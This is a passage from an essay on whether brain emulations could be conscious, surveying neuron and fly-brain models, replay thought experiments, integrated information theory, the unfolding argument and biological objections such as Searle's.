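3. populations of neurons, with their average activity;
4. individual neurons that fire;
5. ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron;
6. concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism;
7. concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes;
8. the ways in which proteins join into complexes;
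9. the positions of these complexes within the cell;
10. single molecules;
11. quantum interactions.

Each level from the fifth down adds to the one above it. Models near the top of the list need little computing power. Davison and Appukuttan (2022) point out in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* that when one equation represents hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, an ordinary desktop computer can solve the equations.

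*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

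Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on wiring, cell types, realism of neurons, ability to change with experience, and several other features. This is more informative than assigning each model a single level of detail, because a model can have very accurate wiring and very crude neurons, as the most successful models of the fly brain do.

### Imitating a single neuron

Integrate-and-fire is the standard crude model of a neuron. It adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold.

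To see how much more a cortical neuron does, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks to predict when different model neurons would fire. A network with a single hidden unit was enough for an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A detailed model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and a dozen ion channels in each section, needed a network seven layers deep with 128 feature channels in each layer for a good match. Given a random millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, this network would assign a higher probability of firing to the correct one about 99 per cent of the time.

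Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could now predict its firing just as well. NMDA receptors let current through only when transmitter reaches them and the local voltage is already raised, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Synapses that are close together and active at about the same time therefore strengthen one another's effects, so the cell does much more than add up its inputs. Even without these receptors, the cell was too complex for the single-unit network that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron.

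An emulation made of integrate-and-fire neurons would therefore often get the timing of firing wrong. But an emulation may not have to simulate NMDA receptors to get the timing right. The seven-layer network has no receptors or dendrites, and runs several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) also reproduced the effect of NMDA receptors with an artificial network, which fired when two inputs arrived close together. Chalmers's chips would have to reproduce the effects of everything else that influences a neuron's firing too.

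The figure of seven layers is a rough measure of the neuron's complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might work with a better training method. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers, while *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the network's performance hardly improves after four. Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested imitated a human cell less accurately than a rat cell, which the researchers attribute to the human cell's larger dendrites and stronger NMDA effects.

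These networks also imitated computer models of neurons, not living cells. The simulated cell's synapses never changed in strength, and nothing like McLean's ATP affected the cell. A living neuron might be harder to imitate over hours or days, as its synapses and chemistry change.

A score of 99 per cent also sounds better than it is, because neurons are silent most of the time. For the integrate-and-fire neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues set their network to raise a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds. That is about two false alarms a second, which is about how often the neuron itself fires. Many of these are probably just slightly mistimed predictions, since the predicted firing clusters within about ten milliseconds of the real firing.

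Whether a model's small errors matter depends on which features of a neuron's output the rest of the brain uses. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but studies of that period predicted only the neuron's average firing rate. Predicting its output at each millisecond required a much deeper network.

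Some of this detail may be unnecessary for vision. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, cite an experiment on neurons in the visual cortex that respond best to lines at a particular angle. Researchers cut off whole branches of the neurons' dendrites, which destroyed thousands of synapses, but the neurons' preferred angles didn't change significantly. However, preferred angle is a coarse measure, and the cuts may well have changed exactly when the neurons fired.

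### Predicting a fly's vision from its wiring

Researchers can also ask how much detail a model of a whole circuit needs. The fruit fly is a good animal for this because researchers have mapped its wiring by imaging very thin slices of its brain with electron microscopes. The map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to each other and through how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds.

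Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this wiring to model the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Almost every neuron is a single compartment with a voltage that leaks away, and none fires spikes, since many of the real neurons don't either. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without any recordings from flies.

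They then compared the model with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in this system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Researchers already knew which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the typical prediction of the ten best versions of the model was right for all of them. The model also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that detect the direction of movement.

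Both the wiring and the training were necessary. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the other numbers at random, the model still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but not for the direction of movement. T4 and T5 cells each come in four subtypes, one for each direction. Giving all the T4 subtypes the same properties, and doing the same for T5, did not make the predictions worse. But merging all the cell types into three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as those of the random model. So the researchers could leave some differences between neurons out of the model but not others, and they had to test each simplification to find out which.

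Judging an emulation by its behaviour can miss differences in how its cells respond. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model with the same wiring on the same motion-detection task. In the group of versions with the lowest average error, the T4c cells responded to upward movement, as they do in real flies. In another group they responded to downward movement, but the average error was only about 0.4 per cent higher. The part of the model that receives these cells' signals had presumably learned to allow for the reversal.

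The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter the responses of many neurons at once. It also covers only motion detection, and the fly's other visual abilities may depend on what the model leaves out.

### Modelling whole brains

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole brain of an adult fly using even simpler assumptions. Shiu also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which describes the work. The model connects more than 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons through over 50 million synapses, and treats each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory. Its one adjustable number sets the strength of every synapse. The researchers chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

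The model predicted which neurons would respond to tastes or to touches on the antennae, which neurons the fly needs for feeding and grooming, and which could trigger these behaviours. Researchers tested the predictions by recording from real flies and by switching neurons on and off. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct. The model achieves this accuracy without electrical synapses, neuromodulation beyond simple excitation and inhibition, or spontaneous activity, so its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

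An earlier model, built by Higuchi and colleagues in 2022, gave its neurons realistic ion channels, but the team had data on only about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons and had to guess the connections from the neurons' shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that this model and a similar one from 2019 had limited power to predict what particular neurons would do. Comparing them with Shiu's model suggests that accurate wiring matters more than realistic neurons for this kind of prediction, but it isn't a clean test because the models also differ in size.

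Researchers have since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which together have about 166,000 neurons. Others have connected Lappalainen's visual model to a simulated fly's body, which used it to follow another fly. Models of mice are much further behind. The largest piece of mouse brain with dense wiring data is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes an artificial network trained to predict the activity of neurons there from what the mouse saw. A network can predict activity without copying its causes, so accurate predictions would not make it an emulation.

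Lack of data is a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power, at least for simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain with one to five compartments per neuron would need about a tenth of a petaflop per second of computing power and one or two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics chip can provide the computing power, but the memory takes several chips. But nobody has recorded from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see each one fire. Without such recordings, researchers can't check whether a model of a whole brain fails because it leaves out a particular chemical.

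Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call the question of which biological details are necessary "central" and "unresolved". They suggest answering it first in small animals, by recording a fly's or fish's activity, mapping the same animal's wiring and molecules, and testing which details a model needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise says the time needed to emulate a human brain depends critically on which features of neurons turn out to be essential.

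### Exact activity and its statistics

Brain activity is partly random, so even a perfect emulation wouldn't reproduce it exactly. For example, the imaginary neuron whose calcium makes no difference to its firing fires on about 22 per cent of steps. A perfect two-state model run alongside it, with its own random numbers, would eventually agree with it on only about 65 per cent of steps. A dummy that never fired would agree with it on 78 per cent.

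A model of a noisy neuron should be tested on whether it produces each firing pattern as often as the neuron does when given the same inputs, not on whether it agrees with the neuron at each step. The perfect model passes the frequency test and the dummy fails it.

Experiments on zebrafish larvae show the difference between the two aims. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of about 3,000 neurons that control eye movements, with wiring from a single fish. It correctly predicted how strongly, on average, different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. Another team trained a network on recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one fish to forecast their activity from moment to moment. In conditions absent from its training data, the network forecast activity one step ahead better than activity further into the future.

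An emulation of the person looking at an apple needs to match the statistics of their neural activity, but probably not the exact course of events. If that person looked at the apple twice from exactly the same starting state, random events in their brain would make some neurons fire at different times, but hardly anyone would expect the apple to look a different colour.

An emulation may still need to include the noise. Suppose a neuron fires whenever its input reaches 1, and its input is a signal of 0.9 plus random fluctuations with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The neuron will fire about 31 per cent of the time. If the emulation replaces the fluctuations with their average, the emulated neuron will never fire.

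The emulation also has to preserve any correlation between the fluctuations in different neurons. If two neurons like this one share fluctuations, they will fire together 31 per cent of the time. If the emulation gives each its own random numbers, they will fire together only about 10 per cent of the time, and a third neuron that responds only when both fire will be much less active than it should be.

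Some of what looks like noise may also be a signal. Suppose heavy firing uses up ATP and makes nearby neurons less likely to fire for a while. A model that replaced the level of ATP with random numbers could get the average amount of firing right, but heavy firing would no longer make its neurons less likely to fire. McLean's argument is strongest for details like this, which vary with what the brain has been doing and affect what it does next. A random number generator can replace a detail that varies independently of everything else.

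### Details that make no difference to firing

The models of neurons and flies show which details help predict activity and behaviour, but none of the researchers tested what anything experiences. Zanichelli and colleagues say that they don't address consciousness.

Suppose an emulation of the person with the apple leaves out ATP, and experiments show that this changes when neurons fire by no more than their ordinary variation. Someone could still claim that ATP helps make the apple look red, and no recording of neurons firing could refute this. The same is true of the electric fields around neurons, or of quantum effects inside them, if leaving them out doesn't affect firing.

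But this claim raises the same difficulty that Chalmers's opponents face with Joe, because it implies a difference in experience that nobody could report.

Finding that a detail does affect firing wouldn't show whether qualia need that detail either. If blocking the NMDA receptors in someone's visual cortex stopped the apple looking red, the cause might be the blocked receptors themselves or the change in firing. Restoring normal firing with electronics wouldn't show which, because the person would say the apple looked red whatever they experienced, as in the cortical replacement trial.

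## Is running the right computation enough?

An emulation can leave out much of the brain's biology and still predict which neurons will fire. Computational functionalists think such an emulation loses nothing that matters to experience, as long as it still performs the brain's computation.

### What computational functionalists claim

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) defines computational functionalism more strictly, as the thesis that the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, though only sufficiency matters for an emulation.

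Anyone who expects an ordinary computer to have qualia when it emulates a brain has to accept four claims:

1. What a system is made of affects its experience only by affecting how its parts interact.
2. The interactions that matter amount to a computation, meaning a set of states and rules for moving between them that a computer could follow.
3. Which computations a physical system performs is a fact about that system, and doesn't depend on how someone chooses to describe it.
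4. A computer running a detailed enough model of a brain performs the brain's computation, and doesn't just describe it.

People who agree that silicon could be conscious can still disagree about whether running the right computation is enough to make it conscious. In his arguments about replacing neurons, Chalmers mainly argues that material doesn't matter. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) also think that silicon could be conscious, but they deny that computation is what makes it so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes IIT as a theory on which consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

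Critics often argue that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison assumes that experience is more like wetness than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Whether that assumption is true is the point in dispute. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that calling a system a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious, and that a critic has to identify what the simulation lacks.

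Functionalists also have to decide how much of the brain's internal workings is part of the right computation. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), one could read global workspace theory as purely functional, in which case even a giant table of inputs and outputs could have a workspace. If the theory instead requires a particular causal arrangement, the table has no workspace.

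### Which computation a physical system performs

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object performs almost any computation if someone labels its states cleverly enough. Take the two components, A and B, that keep ringing a bell after a flash of light. They alternate between "A on, B off" and "A off, B on". Suppose a stone in the morning sun warms by a tenth of a degree every minute. We could let 10.0 degrees stand for "A on, B off", 10.1 degrees for "A off, B on", 10.2 degrees for "A on, B off" again, and so on. The stone then goes through the same sequence as the components. With enough labels, it could match everything a brain does in a morning. If the right computation were enough for consciousness, the stone would therefore be conscious.

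The usual answer, which Chalmers helped to develop, is that the match must also hold for inputs that never arrived. A and B have four possible joint states, and at each step a flash either comes or doesn't, so their rules cover eight cases. A run that begins with a single flash tests only three of them. Under these rules, both components would have stayed off without any flash, and a second flash one step after the first would have turned both on together. The stone's temperature doesn't depend on flashes in this way. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation also requires a separate part for each component, so a single temperature can't stand for both A and B.

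Kanai and Ma think an implementation needs more than the right transitions, because an observer might find those in a complicated object by grouping its states artificially. They require the groups to reflect real causal differences within the system, so that moving it from one group to another changes what it does next in a lawful way. The system's current group must also predict which groups it will be in later, and models based only on firing may fail to meet this condition.

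Under these conditions, the stone no longer counts as a mind. But they make a system's computation depend partly on things that never happen, while experience seems to depend on what actually happens in the brain. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin turned this into an objection. He imagined a machine called Olympia that goes through a fixed series of movements matching one run of a computation. He then attached spare machinery that would take over and respond correctly if the input were different. The spare machinery never moves in the actual run, so it is hard to see how attaching it could make Olympia conscious.

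### Playing back a brain's activity

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) ask a similar question about a living brain. They imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They start from the hypothesis that her neurons' firing causes her experience. They then imagine changing her brain in three steps and ask after each whether she would still see green.

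1. Without showing her the light, researchers make every neuron repeat its recorded activity. They use a voltage clamp, a device that sets the voltage across a neuron's membrane and overrides whatever other neurons are signalling. All her neurons fire as before and she presses the button, but no neuron makes another one fire.
2. While the replay runs, the researchers block every synapse in her brain. This doesn't change the firing, because the clamps already control it.
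3. Surgeons cut out her visual cortex and keep it alive, and the researchers replay its activity there, first with the tissue still in place and then at a distance from the rest of her brain.

The surgeons could keep cutting until the neurons were all in different places. Someone who thinks the firing is enough would have to say that these scattered neurons together see green. Anyone who thinks the experience ends at an earlier step has to say what that step removed. On a theory based on the brain's electric field, the experience could end because the surgery changes the field. Gidon and colleagues think that several other theories, including global workspace theory, give no clear reason to say the experience ends at any step, because the replay could reproduce the pattern of activity that each theory associates with consciousness.

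A functionalist can object at the first step because, during the replay, each neuron would fire at its recorded times even if all its neighbours fell silent. The neurons therefore no longer follow the rules that made up the computation. A global workspace theorist can object similarly, because no process uses the information it receives during the replay. The woman still presses the button, but the clamps would make her do that whatever she experienced.

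Gidon and colleagues point out that if researchers replayed the activity of a heart's cells, the heart would still pump blood. Why should replay work for a heart but not for a brain? A functionalist can answer that pumping depends only on how the cells move, whereas computing also depends on why one state follows another. A film of a calculator showing 7 + 5 = 12 isn't adding anything. But the functionalist is again assuming that experience is like addition, so this answer won't persuade anyone who thinks experience is more like pumping.

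The disagreement could eventually affect the design of visual implants. Gidon and colleagues note that if experience depends on neurons influencing one another, an implant that precisely controlled a large enough area of cortex might reduce a patient's visual experience instead of improving it. Current implants have far less control than this would require.

### A clamp that does nothing

The same researchers later designed a replay that leaves the neurons' influence on one another intact. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a computer model of a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons, each neuron receiving signals from three of the others. Green light activates both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates at most one node, and only one neuron fires. The researchers invite readers to substitute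 any computation they think would produce experience, since few people would expect one this simple to do so.

They recorded the five neurons' response to green light and replayed it with a different kind of clamp control. The clamp measured each neuron's voltage continuously and injected current only if the voltage departed from the recording. They then tried the replay under different lights.

| Light during the replay | What the clamp does | What the neurons do |
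|---|---|---|
| None | Supplies the input missing from both nodes | All five fire |
| Red | Supplies the input missing from one node | All five fire |
| Green | Injects no current | All five fire |

With green light, the neurons make one another fire exactly as they would if the clamp were off. But while the clamp is on, they would fire the same way under any other light. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened under other inputs. If those possibilities are part of the computation, the clamp has changed it. A functionalist then seems forced to say that the clamp could alter or end an experience without changing anything that happens in the neurons.

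An argument like Chalmers's dancing qualia makes this harder to accept. Suppose the clamp covers only part of a person's visual cortex, and someone keeps switching it on and off while she looks at a green light. Her experience might come and go while every neuron in her brain behaved the same way throughout, and she would never notice. A functionalist who finds this incredible when surgeons switch between neurons and silicon should find it incredible here too.

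A functionalist could still accept the result, because how a system would behave in other circumstances is a real fact about it, even if those circumstances never arise. A car with a limiter set to 50 miles an hour differs from one without a limiter, even if both are travelling at 30. But a functionalist who argues this way can no longer use the dancing qualia argument with much conviction.

It seems better to deny that the idle clamp is part of the computation. The neurons still follow their own rules, and the clamp, which is outside them, would interfere only if the light were different. Gidon and colleagues agree that wearing glasses that turned every colour green wouldn't affect the computation behind the person's experience of green. They think the clamp is different because it controls the cortical neurons themselves, so the network can no longer reach the states that red light would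 have produced.

Kanai and Ma offer a principle that a functionalist could use here, although they apply it to Maudlin's Olympia, not to the clamp. They count a part as belonging to the relevant organisation only if it helps to produce the system's present state. Olympia's spare machinery fails this test, so it can't make her conscious. A clamp that injects no current also seems to fail it, so it can't take away the woman's experience. But the clamp constantly measures the neurons, so this reply works only if measuring without intervening counts as doing nothing.

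Living neurons are noisy, so the clamp couldn't go long without correcting them. But a computer can run an emulation through exactly the same states repeatedly, so functionalists can't dismiss the problem on the grounds that the experiment is impossible.

### Integrated information theory

IIT implies that the idle clamp would greatly reduce consciousness, and its supporters don't regard this as a problem. The theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies an experience with a structure of possible causes and effects inside a physical system. Gidon and colleagues note that on this theory a brain could be highly conscious while all its neurons were silent, as long as they kept their power to affect one another.

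Two counters illustrate what IIT measures. Each has two units, A and B, and rings a bell whenever both are off. In the one-way counter, A switches between on and off at every step, and B switches if A is on. In the two-way counter, A's next state is the opposite of B's current state, and B's next state is A's current state.

| Step | One-way counter | Two-way counter | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A off, B off | A off, B off | Rings |
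| 1 | A on, B off | A on, B off | Silent |
| 2 | A off, B on | A on, B on | Silent |
| 3 | A on, B on | A off, B on | Silent |
| 4 | A off, B off | A off, B off | Rings |

Both counters cycle through four states and ring at the same times. To see how integrated each one is, we can cut one unit's influence on the other and substitute a random signal. In the two-way counter, cutting either connection makes one unit's next state random, so the chance that the counter will move to the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one bit. In the one-way counter, B has no influence on A, so cutting that direction loses no information.

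IIT scores a system by the cut that makes the least difference. It therefore gives the one-way counter as a whole a score of zero and treats it as two separate but connected units, while it treats the two-way counter as one thing. The full calculation is more complicated and also considers what can be inferred from the present state about the previous one. The result is the system's integrated information, written as a small φ. IIT calls a set of units a complex if it has a higher φ than any set that overlaps it, and holds that only complexes are conscious.

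IIT describes what a complex experiences in terms of its cause-effect structure. This structure consists of what the present state of each unit and each combination of units implies about the complex's previous and next states, and how these implications overlap. According to IIT, the form of the structure is the quality of the experience, such as how red looks, and its total, capital Φ, is the amount of consciousness.

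*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives a larger example with three systems of three units each. All three respond to an input by stepping through the same eight states in the same order, but their units are connected differently. Their cause-effect structures also differ, and one system splits into two smaller complexes.

None of this contradicts Chalmers yet. The two counters aren't functional isomorphs at the level of their components, because the components follow different rules. If engineers replaced every neuron in a brain with its own chip and connected the chips in the same way, the causes and effects might stay the same too. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a short defence of IIT, accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense we are. IIT conflicts with Chalmers when a single computer does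 the work of all the chips.

### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay and colleagues use IIT to compare a system of four on/off units, called PQRS, with a basic computer that simulates it and is functionally equivalent to it. The computer stores its program in memory, so it can simulate a different system if someone changes the program. Chandaria and colleagues report the results in "ibits", IIT's unit of integrated information. PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, while the computer has 117 units but a Φ below 6 ibits.

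In PQRS, the four units affect one another directly. In the computer, their states are values in memory, and one value can affect another only after the circuits read the values and the instructions and write a result. Most parts of the hardware have little direct influence on most others. *What we are is more than what we do* therefore predicts that a computer will break up into many pieces with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it runs.

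Findlay and colleagues also show that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They conclude that a computer might be able to simulate every neuron in a human brain without replicating its experience. According to IIT, one can't tell from the software whether an emulation of the person looking at the apple sees red. An emulation running on an ordinary computer probably wouldn't, but the same model built from chips connected like neurons might.

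The calculation shows what IIT implies, but not that IIT is true. Nobody has independent evidence that PQRS experiences anything, let alone that it experiences more than the computer does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a simple grid could be conscious. Many people see this as a reason to doubt the measure.

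*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises IIT by imagining the gradual replacement of neurons. We can extend this thought experiment by starting with a brain in which every neuron has been replaced by its own chip, then moving the chips' work to a central computer a few at a time. IIT implies that the original silicon brain could be conscious but the final computer isn't. Yet the person would behave the same throughout and insist that nothing had changed, like Joe in the fading qualia argument. A supporter of IIT can reply that introspection isn't reliable here, but that reply faces the same problems as it did for biological theorists.

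### How IIT chooses the grain

IIT has a rule, called exclusion, for choosing the grain at which to describe a system. Among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. The rule determines which parts of the brain belong to the complex, what its units are and how long its time steps last.

The finest grain doesn't always have the highest φ. Suppose that three molecules in a neuron each respond correctly to a signal 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority will be correct about 97 per cent of the time. A description that tracks only the majority therefore has more reliable causes and effects than one that tracks each molecule, and may have a higher φ.

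If φ in a human brain is highest at the grain of neurons, an emulation needs physical units that affect one another as neurons do, but it doesn't need a counterpart for each molecule. If φ is highest at a finer grain, copying the neurons isn't enough. IIT therefore offers a way to find the critical level that Chandaria and colleagues define, but nobody can carry out the calculation for a brain. Even 117 units can be divided into two groups in about 8 × 10³⁴ ways, and a full search would also have to consider different grains and different sets of units.

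Exclusion also allows consciousness to change abruptly. Suppose a whole brain has a φ of 5.0 and one part has a φ of 4.9, so only the whole is conscious. If replacing one neuron outside that part lowers the whole brain's φ to 4.8, the part becomes the complex, and the experience of the whole disappears at once. Chalmers finds this kind of sudden loss hard to believe, although IIT gives a reason for it to happen at that neuron.

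### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that no experiment could support what IIT implies about systems like these. Any network with feedback loops has a counterpart without loops that behaves the same way for any chosen length of time. To build one for the two components that ring the bell, engineers would make a copy of A and of B for every time step. The copy of A for step 5, for example, would receive its signal from the copy of B for step 4. The unfolded system would ring at the same times as the original until it ran out of copies. But its signals only travel forwards, so its φ as a whole is zero under IIT.

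With a hundred billion neurons and a thousand steps a second, unfolding one minute of a brain's activity would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ copies of neurons, but the argument doesn't require anyone to build this. The unfolded brain would give the same reports and show the same behaviour as the original in every experiment, yet IIT implies that only the original is conscious. Because scientists test theories of consciousness against reports and other behaviour, Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT, and any other theory based on causal structure, is either false or outside science.

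Supporters of IIT reply that the argument treats consciousness as a matter of what a system does. *What we are is more than what we do* argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so two systems can behave the same way but differ in experience. IIT researchers start from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified, and ask what physical structure could have corresponding features. They test the resulting theory on people whose reports they have reason to trust, and only then apply it to unfamiliar systems.

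One test case is the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains most of the brain's neurons. People with severe damage to it usually remain conscious. IIT's supporters explain this by pointing out that its parts mostly work separately, with little of the feedback found in the cortex. Other theories can explain it too. A global workspace theorist would say that the cerebellum isn't part of the workspace.

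The unfolding argument shows that we can't tell from reports whether IIT is right about the unfolded brain, but we can't tell from them whether functionalists are right about it either. Inferring identical experience from identical reports requires the further assumption that experience can't vary independently of input and output. Many functionalists reject that assumption too, since they think a system's internal organisation matters to experience.

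### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Kanai and Ma defend a form of functionalism that takes account of internal organisation without adopting IIT's measure. They compare systems by what would happen if someone intervened on a system's internal parts. Two systems share the relevant organisation only if every intervention on one has a counterpart in the other with corresponding effects.

By this standard, the bell system differs from its unfolded version. If someone holds A off in the original, the bell will stay silent no matter how many more flashes arrive. No single part of the unfolded version has this effect, so one would have to hold off every copy of A. A table that lists when to ring after each series of flashes resembles the original even less, because nothing in it corresponds to A or B. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument works against theories based only on inputs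 and outputs, but not against theirs. They are right about organisation, but this doesn't answer the complaint about testing. Interventions can show that the two systems differ inside, but not whether the difference matters to experience.

A computer simulation can meet the standard. Kanai and Ma give the example of a system with two parts, whose states a computer stores in two memory cells. If someone changes the value in one cell, the later values change as they would in the original system. The same could be true of the stored values for P, Q, R and S, even though the computer's circuits are connected quite differently from PQRS.

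Kanai and Ma trace their disagreement with IIT to two assumptions. When IIT researchers assess a computer, they take its hardware elements as the units. Kanai and Ma think a unit might instead be a combination of hardware elements, if that captures the system's own dynamics better. They also don't assume exclusion. Without it, a simulation could have experience at the grain of its stored values, whether or not anything was conscious at the grain of its circuits. They claim only that the case against simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, not that they have refuted it.

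Giving up exclusion could make it unclear which experience a person is reporting. If a computer can support experience at more than one grain, perhaps a brain can too, and there might be one experience at the grain of neurons and another at the grain of brain regions. Kanai and Ma acknowledge having no rule for choosing the relevant grain. They suggest that some measure of integration might provide one, which would bring their view closer to IIT.

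They prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, two systems that share it have the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give an approximate version, which is more relevant to an emulation that simplifies neurons. Suppose the brain's organisation and the emulation's differ by less than ε, and any change in organisation changes experience by at most L times as much. Then the two experiences differ by less than Lε.

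A slight error in the model neurons might make the apple look a slightly different red if L is small, but might change the experience a great deal if L is very large. Nobody knows the value of L, and there is no agreed way to measure differences in organisation or in experience. As the inequality makes clear, a functionalist has to assume that small changes in a simplified emulation's organisation can't make large changes in its experience.

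### What philosophers and researchers believe

Functionalism is popular among philosophers but far from universally accepted. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. Asked which view of consciousness they accepted or leaned towards, about a third of those who answered chose functionalism, making it the most common answer, ahead of dualism, eliminativism, identity theory and panpsychism. Asked "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?", just over half chose death and just over a quarter chose survival.

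The question about uploading is whether the original person would survive. Someone could believe that the emulation would see the apple exactly as that person did and still think the person had died and a new one had replaced them.

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) surveyed 166 consciousness researchers through the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Asked whether machines such as robots could have consciousness, now or in the future, about two thirds said yes or probably yes. A supporter of IIT could give that answer with chips connected like neurons in mind, while denying that any ordinary computer would ever be conscious. These surveys also measure only opinion.

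## Theories on which biology or electric fields matter

Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should identify what it lacks. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed answers, including metabolism, the chemistry of signals between neurons, and the electromagnetic field that neurons produce.

Someone who says that a physical detail of the brain matters may be making either of two claims. The first is that the detail affects what neurons do. Experiments can test this, and if it is true, the emulation needs extra variables. The second is that qualia require the detail itself, so an emulation that reproduced all its effects by other means would still lack qualia. Evidence for the first claim does not necessarily support the second. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad recommends asking whether any given finding about biology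 bears on the claim that consciousness requires biology, a test that many findings would fail.

### Storms and calculators

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle pointed out that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to be different. On his view, brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, and a machine would need equivalent powers, which a program alone can't supply. He didn't say which features of neurons provide these powers, so his view leaves open what would have to be added to an emulation.

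The usual reply is that simulating some things, such as addition, produces the real thing. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that someone who emulates an old Atari games console on a laptop can actually play its games. Another commenter suspects that consciousness is similar to thinking, and that thinking is computational, but hasn't seen a compelling argument for this.

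The physicist Sean Carroll gave Block a different reply on his podcast in January 2026, saying that a simulated person standing in the storm would say they were getting wet. But that report is no better evidence of experience than the emulation's report that the apple looks red.

Block answered that the word "simulation" is misleading, and that the issue is whether a system that carries out the same computation must share the original's mental properties. A machine can carry out the computations that describe freezing without anything freezing, but a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block thinks we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. The storm example therefore shows only that a simulation can lack a property of what it simulates. To show that an emulation of perception lacks qualia, a critic needs a theory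 of what qualia depend on.

### Brain rhythms and living cells

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) conjectures that felt experience depends on a combination of signals between particular neurons, sent through synapses, and large-scale electrical rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect as brain waves. These rhythms come partly from ions moving across cell membranes in amounts too small to make a neuron fire, so a model that tracks only firing leaves out some of this activity.

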